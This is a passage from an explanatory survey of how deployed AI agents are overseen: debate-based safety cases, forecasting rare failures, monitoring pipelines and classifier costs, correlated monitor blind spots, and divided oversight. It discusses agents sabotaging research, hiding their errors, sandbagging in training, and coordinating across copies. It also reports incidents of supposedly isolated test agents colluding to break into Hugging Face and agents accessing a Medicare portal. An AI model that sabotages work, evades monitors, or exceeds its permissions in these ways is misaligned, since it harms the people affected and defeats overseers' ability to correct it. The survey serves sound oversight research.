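Both violation rates came close to the target, although the overseers were weaker than the agent. The restraint lowered the agent's performance a little in the game but a lot in the software test, where the agent solved only slightly more problems than it would have by always taking the fallback.

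The method is hard to use more widely mainly because someone has to observe the losses. In the software test, the researchers knew which solutions had flaws because they had asked for them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings the true result is rarely available, or comes from a judge who makes mistakes. If that judge missed half of all violations, the method could settle at an actual violation rate of 20% while appearing to meet its target of 10%. The target is also an average across all decisions, so the rate at one hospital could be much higher. And the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

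### A safety case based on debate

Debate is one possible source of the judgements needed for continued correction. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, combined debate with the low-stakes condition in an outline of a safety case. The outline concerns a hypothetical agent, slightly better than humans, that does AI research inside the company that built it. They focus most on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

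The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours and get back something like a research paper. Then they reset the data centre. A checking model debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if every debate finds it true.

The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
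2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. An agent with so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The safety case relies on continued training to support its claim about deployment. Every answer and action remains subject to debate, and developers retrain the model every k steps, so the agent has the same incentive to be truthful as it had in training and learns from new cases if its work changes. A model that imitates human judges decides most of the debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, so the safety case depends on how well that model copies the judges instead of on sampling decisions.

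The claim about harm depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in each run. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a project takes 100 bad actions. The average is only 10 bad actions per run, but this doesn't rule out sabotage, because one run in ten could have 100 bad actions and the others none. An agent that wanted to do harm would have good reason to concentrate its errors like this. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much damage as it can. They also say that the argument fails if separate runs can work together, which copies of one model might manage without exchanging messages. Resetting the data centre removes most chances to coordinate, but a hospital can't wipe its records every 12 hours.

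They also extend Christiano's bound to allow for mistakes in the judging:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of cases in which the agent is wrong even after it has learned to debate well. If ε′ is 0.1% and each mistake costs up to $100, these mistakes could cost up to $10 million over 100 million decisions. That is only 10 cents per decision, but the average doesn't fall with experience, because training on the same judgements won't remove the errors.

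The safety case fails when stakes are high because it relies on the claim that a few errors can't do unacceptable harm, which is then false by definition. Continued training also no longer supports the claim about deployment, since one error may do irreparable damage before any retraining. An agent could behave well throughout training and wait for an opportunity to do something catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to check several possible actions before the agent carries one out, or searching for situations in which the model would misbehave, but they are far from confident that either will work.

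Even for low stakes, they say the argument is not strong with current techniques. One large gap is that a model might deliberately avoid certain successful strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They still think the approach could be valuable if it let developers use early, carefully confined systems to research how to make later ones safe.

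### Forecasting rare failures

An overseer of a high-stakes system needs to know about failures too rare to turn up in a sample. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast them from smaller tests. They measured how likely each query was to produce the bad behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. A query that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always look safe if someone tries it once.

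"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the risk from the worst query rises fairly regularly with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a given behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 60. The paper makes its forecasts by fitting this pattern to the 10 highest probabilities in a test and extending the line.

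In their main experiment, they generated queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for such misuse were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Across all test sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close. About 34% were too low, the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler statistical method underestimated the risk about twice as often.

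The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts for work in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. This comes closer to testing one model across many settings, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in real work.

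Tiny risks can also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of causing a failure, there is about a 63% chance of at least one failure. A developer can use forecasting to identify this risk before deployment, whereas a random sample of 10,000 queries would probably contain no failures.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, with queries from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when people use a model in new ways or change their queries to get round its defences. They also identified dangerous answers by looking for particular sentences or keywords, which an overseer could not do for a subtly bad medical decision. Forecasting therefore reduces the number of cases an overseer has to examine but does not make each one easier to judge.

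### Estimating failures from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a model's failure rate without relying on samples of its behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan from one ARC researcher's perspective, not the organisation's. Developers would follow a model's training and record the structure that forms in its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Even if they had never seen a catastrophic output, they would use this record to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to reduce it.

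The rule of three assumes that unreviewed decisions are like the reviewed ones. ARC aims for methods that never assume this about a model. The researcher illustrates the difference by asking how many of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. Sampling would suggest that even cases lead by 4 percentage points across the whole billion. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a reason to expect an equal split and corrects it only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so it stays very close to equal. If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate could be very poor, and ARC hopes that someone can then find out why it is wrong and include that reason in the estimate.

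ARC has made this work for a simple type of neural network, the multilayer perceptron. Its method calculates how the spread of possible values changes from one layer to the next. It estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, on average over networks with random weights and when the inputs follow a bell curve.

Training gives a real model's weights a structure that random weights lack, and a dangerous tendency would be in that structure. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs. Developers would still have to sample what users do, because they can't calculate from a model's weights how often people ask it about homework or relationships. He considers this safer than sampling the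 model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, while nothing has shaped the world's data in that way.

If the method worked on real models, the effort of checking for rare failures would depend on the number of models and the variety of their inputs, but barely on the number of decisions. A developer could make one estimate for a billion decisions in similar hospitals, but might need a new one for a bank. Somebody would also have to define a catastrophe precisely enough to calculate its probability, and the definition might have to change with the setting.

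## One monitoring system or many overseers

An overseer who samples decisions can leave most of them unread. A single automated monitor can read all of them because its owner can run a copy alongside every deployment. People then deal only with what the monitor passes on.

### From records to a human decision

A monitoring pipeline typically has five stages:

1. Records: software logs what each agent was asked to do, what it did and what happened.
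2. First filter: a cheap check looks at everything and picks out the small share that might be a problem.
3. Stronger review: a more capable and expensive model examines what the filter picked out.
4. Summary: a model condenses the remaining cases and groups similar ones.
5. Escalation: a person decides whether something went wrong and what to do about it.

The earlier calculation of how many bad decisions a person catches extends to all five stages. Suppose the logs, the filter and the summary each preserve 95% of bad decisions, while the stronger review and the person each recognise 90% of those they see. If the stages fail independently, then

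share of bad decisions caught = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 69%

Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank that uses AI agents to take on new clients. They expect that storing and processing a log of every reasoning step, tool use and message between agents would be impractically expensive. They recommend logging less detail and watching the riskiest deployments most closely, since an agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. Security teams made a similar compromise with network traffic, for example by logging one packet of data in every 1,000. The drawback is that some records won't exist when an investigator needs them.

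### What monitoring costs

The best published figures come from Anthropic's classifiers, models trained to recognise forbidden content, mainly assistance with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

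*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computation. Its first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. If the probe's score is high, a separate model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

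The saving follows from a simple formula:

cost per exchange = cost of the filter + share passed on × cost of the stronger check

An intermediate version had a filter that used a third as much compute as the stronger check and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the stronger check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this version averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the average falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

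The researchers paid people to try to defeat each version. They considered a weakness serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check that sees both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
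| Cheap filter, then stronger check | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger check | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Giving one check both the request and the reply halved the rate of serious weaknesses, which fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that judges do better with context. The improvement in the last row is less certain because it rests on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

Srikumar and Nguyen put the extra cost of the latest system at about 1% of the cost of running the model. If that share stays constant, a developer with ten times as many deployments pays ten times as much for monitoring, but its running costs are also ten times as high. So the number of deployments alone need not stop an automated overseer from keeping up.

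However, these classifiers screen for only a few known kinds of dangerous content. Judging whether an agent treated a bank's client fairly would probably take more compute, because the monitor would have to process a longer record and the bank's rules. The system also still depends on a weaker overseer to recognise what a stronger model has done, since the stronger check is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it monitors.

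### What developers report about their own agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly.

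Many of the alerts came from people who were deliberately testing the system, so the monitor detects some bad behaviour, but the figures don't measure how much it misses. Because it reads a session only after it ends, it can't stop anything the agent does during it.

Google DeepMind has reviewed a million coding tasks in a similar way. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the flagged events came from agents that misinterpreted a request or were too eager to complete it.

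### A million false alarms a day

A monitor can have a low rate of false alarms and still overwhelm the people who deal with them. Suppose agents take a billion harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

1,000,000,000 actions × 0.1% = 1,000,000 false alarms

1,000,000 false alarms × 2 minutes ÷ 480 minutes per shift ≈ 4,200 eight-hour shifts

If another 1,000 actions a day are harmful and the monitor catches 900 of them, only about one alert in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who gets through 240 alerts in a shift will see a real one about once every five shifts, which is likely to produce approval fatigue. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of those in security operations centres experience burnout.

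A second automated check can remove most of this work. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alerts, people receive 10,000 false alarms and 810 real alerts. They can review these in about 45 shifts, and one alert in 13 is real. But the two checks together miss 190 of the 1,000 harmful actions, whereas the first alone missed 100.

The developer could make the first filter more sensitive to compensate, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Their probe can flag 5.5% of exchanges because a flag only triggers another check, not a refusal. At that rate, a billion actions would produce 55 million flags, and the stronger check would have to dismiss more than 99.98% of them to leave only 10,000 for people. It would dismiss fewer if it tended to flag the same harmless actions as the filter.

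### Monitors that miss the same things

Suppose an unusual instruction leads an agent to take the same harmful action in 10,000 deployments. If each deployment's monitor had an independent 10% chance of missing the action, about 9,000 monitors would flag it, and the developer would soon know. But copies of one monitor that see nearly the same records will probably all catch it or all miss it. Both setups could catch 90% of harmful actions on average, but the chance that no monitor flags the action rises from practically zero with independent monitors to about 10% with copies.

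How much a developer would gain by using different models as monitors depends on how far their mistakes overlap, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because they are both usually right. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. The measure that the researchers started from counts only agreement beyond this:

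similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If this continues, the overseers best able to judge a very capable system will also be the most likely to share its blind spots. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models released by early 2025, and the researchers don't know what causes the trend.

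They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. The judge Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could check against the correct answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

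Shared mistakes limit the benefit of extra monitors, as they do for majority votes among helpers in amplification. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful actions, each monitor misses 100 of them, and an action escapes only if every monitor misses it. The middle column below assumes that half of each monitor's misses are ones that all the monitors share:

| Monitors | Escape if all misses are independent | Escape if half the misses are shared | Escape if the monitors are identical |
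|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | Almost none | 50 | 100 |

When monitors share half their misses, adding more monitors cannot bring total misses below 50. It also produces more false alarms. If any one of three monitors can raise an alert, and their false alarms are independent, a billion actions a day produce nearly 3 million false alarms, compared with 1 million for a single monitor.

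Adding a monitor that works differently may help more than adding another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe used almost no extra compute. They had trained all of these monitors on the same kind of data, so the difference came from what each one examined. The test covered only known attacks on one kind of safeguard, but it suggests that an overseer with limited resources should add monitors that examine different kinds of evidence before adding more copies of the same monitor.

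Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, make the same recommendation on theoretical grounds. They argue that AI supervisors built like the agents they watch can inherit those agents' biases, and that supervisors who adjust to one another's judgements can begin to fail together. They recommend using varied sources of evidence and giving supervisors separate authority, but have not tested either experimentally.

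### Patterns across many deployments

A central overseer can notice things that even a local overseer with perfect judgement would miss. Suppose an agent in one shop makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The shop's overseer sees a mistake about every ten days. If an update doubles the error rate, the overseer sees one about every five days, and could take months to be sure that anything has changed. A central overseer watching 10,000 such shops will see mistakes rise from about 1,000 a day to about 2,000, and will notice the change on the first day.

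Some harms arise only from the combined actions of several agents. Bisconti and colleagues cite market simulations in which agents that behaved acceptably on their own came to set prices above the competitive level. A shopkeeper who checked just one agent would see a reasonable price. Agents can also each release a harmless piece of information that reveals something confidential when combined with the others, much as in Janssen's example of the trading desk.

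Anthropic has published two methods for finding patterns like these. Tamkin and colleagues described one of them, Clio, in 2024. A model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst can start with a broad topic and narrow it down without reading anyone's conversation. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam to push websites up search rankings, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

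The other method, hierarchical summarisation, is for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal a click farm, an operation that fakes interest in a website or advertisement, because the clicks look suspicious only when thousands are seen together.

Privacy protections limit what these methods can find. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, since a description of one unusual conversation might identify the person who had it. As a result, it may miss a dangerous use of a model that appears in only one or two conversations. Summaries have a similar weakness, because they may all omit a detail that seems unimportant in each session.

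A more basic obstacle is that no single organisation has all the records. The developer may have a record of what its model wrote, while a bank knows what happened to the client and a payment company knows where the money went. Srikumar and Nguyen say these organisations do not share this data. They propose a common format for recording which model acted, which tools it used and what data it read, with privacy rules built in from the start.

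The available tools are also better at watching agents one at a time. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) examined 22 products for managing agents and found that none fully covered failures that arise between agents. They did their own scoring from public information, so they may have missed features that a company hadn't documented.

### Two incidents that took time to detect

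In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found out that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

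An investigation published in August by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the test involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One company ran all of these agents, so records scattered among many developers can't explain the delay. But the evidence of the break-in itself was at Hugging Face.

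The other incident took longer to discover. In June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August.

Delays like these matter because the low-stakes condition requires correction before the damage adds up. The two incidents show that a leading developer can take days or weeks to learn what its own agents have done outside the company. They are too few to establish how long detection usually takes, and nobody can count the incidents that remain undetected.

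### What many overseers can add

The alternative to a single overseer is to give each hospital, bank or firm its own. A local overseer is more likely than a central one to know the facts and rules that apply there.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending-machine shop in its office, where it lost money. Anthropic tried again with better models and better oversight, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive, and the results improved substantially. But when the same system moved to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The oversight that had worked earlier failed with these new customers. This is only an anecdote, and the journalists may simply have tried harder to fool the system.

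Separate overseers also avoid a single point of failure. If a central monitor stops working, or someone learns how to deceive it, every deployment loses its protection at once. Local monitors provide this advantage only if they differ from one another. If a thousand hospitals buy the same monitoring product, their monitors may all miss the same problems.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026) work out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* how to divide decisions so that agents can protect against one another's mistakes. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. An arrangement has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every possible harmful outcome.

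In one example, there are six factories and three lakes. The factories act in turn, and each is connected to two lakes and can discharge its waste into either. The fish in a lake die if all four factories connected to it discharge there. If one AI agent decides for all six factories, it can always prevent harm, but nothing protects the fish if that agent fails. If instead one agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three, each can spread its waste so that every lake receives one load. No lake can then receive four loads, whatever the other agent does. The fish die only if both agents fail to do this, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

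Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it. For example, two-oversight never requires three agents if the designer divides the decisions correctly. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for finding such a division. Their result counts against the idea that safety comes from adding overseers.

The guarantee covers the agents' ability to prevent harm, not whether they notice it, so two agents with the same blind spot could both fail to act. It also requires the designer to have a complete map of the possible decisions and to know which outcomes are harmful. That is feasible for six factories but not for an agent that does open-ended work in thousands of settings.

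### Gaps between overseers

Dividing control can also lead to harm that nobody was in a position to prevent. Mohsen and Naumov show this with a smaller version of their example, in which three factories each dump one load of waste and two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, the third must put a second load into one of those lakes, which kills the fish there.

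The third factory couldn't have saved the fish. The second could have chosen B, but the third could then still have poisoned A. The first couldn't guarantee a safe result either. Nobody is responsible under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, and they call this a responsibility gap. The gap disappears if one company controls the second and third factories, because it can always send their waste to the two lakes that the first didn't use. In this case, a single decision-maker is safer than several.

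A similar difficulty arises in law. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company develops a model, another builds an agent on it and a third deploys the agent. The EU's AI Act gives each company duties, but the companies know different things, and agents widen those differences. If a hospital's agent harms a patient, the hospital may blame the model, while the developer may blame the hospital's instructions.

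Separate overseers may also have to repeat one another's work. If the same fault affects 10,000 hospitals and each spends ten hours tracing it, they spend 100,000 hours in total on work that a central team could have done once. They could avoid this by sharing what they find, but a hospital may be reluctant to publicise its mistakes.

### Agents that cross from one organisation to another

A company can choose between central and local monitoring for its own agents, but it often can't for agents that deal with other organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations by how much authority the organisations share:

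- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer processes claims internally.
- Federated governance: several organisations use a shared platform and accept its rules.
- Open environments: agents meet on the public internet, with no central authority.

A single overseer is practical within one organisation, which can collect all its agents' records and stop any of them. On a shared platform, the operator could look for patterns across members, but only in the data that the rules require members to record and share. On the open internet, each organisation can monitor only its own side of an exchange. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

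A combination of local and central overseers would suit the first two situations. Each hospital could judge individual decisions using records that never leave the building, and send a central team only error counts by type and short reports of anything unusual. The central team could then spot a rise in errors across all the hospitals without seeing a patient's file. It would still miss harm that shows only when someone compares detailed records from two hospitals, because the reports would leave those details out.

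### Separate checks under a very large gap in ability

Having several kinds of check is reassuring because one can work when another fails. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of central banks, which are checked by transparency, the duty to answer questions and the threat of dismissal. A legislature may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but it can question the governor about the results and appoint someone else if they are poor.

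Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the overseen system is far more capable than its overseers. Explanations and answers to questions are useful only if somebody can tell whether they are good, and nobody can sensibly decide when to replace the system without judging its performance. All three checks therefore depend on the ability to judge what the system says and does, and they fail together if the overseers lack it. Adding a regulator, an auditor and a court wouldn't help much if all of them had to rely on the system's own account of its work.

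The argument is philosophical and leaves open how large the gap in ability must be. Some safeguards also depend less than others on judging the system's reasoning. Rost treats shutdown power and limits on the system's role as separate cases, which can fail for other reasons. An overseer can still withhold permissions from a system it doesn't understand, which is the equivalent of Ashby's tortoise shell.

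Rost also assumes a single AI authority, but acknowledges that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another and change the result. Such systems could make judgments that people could not. But people would have to know that the systems disagreed when one of them was wrong. The mistakes of today's more capable models overlap, which is a reason to test this before relying on it.
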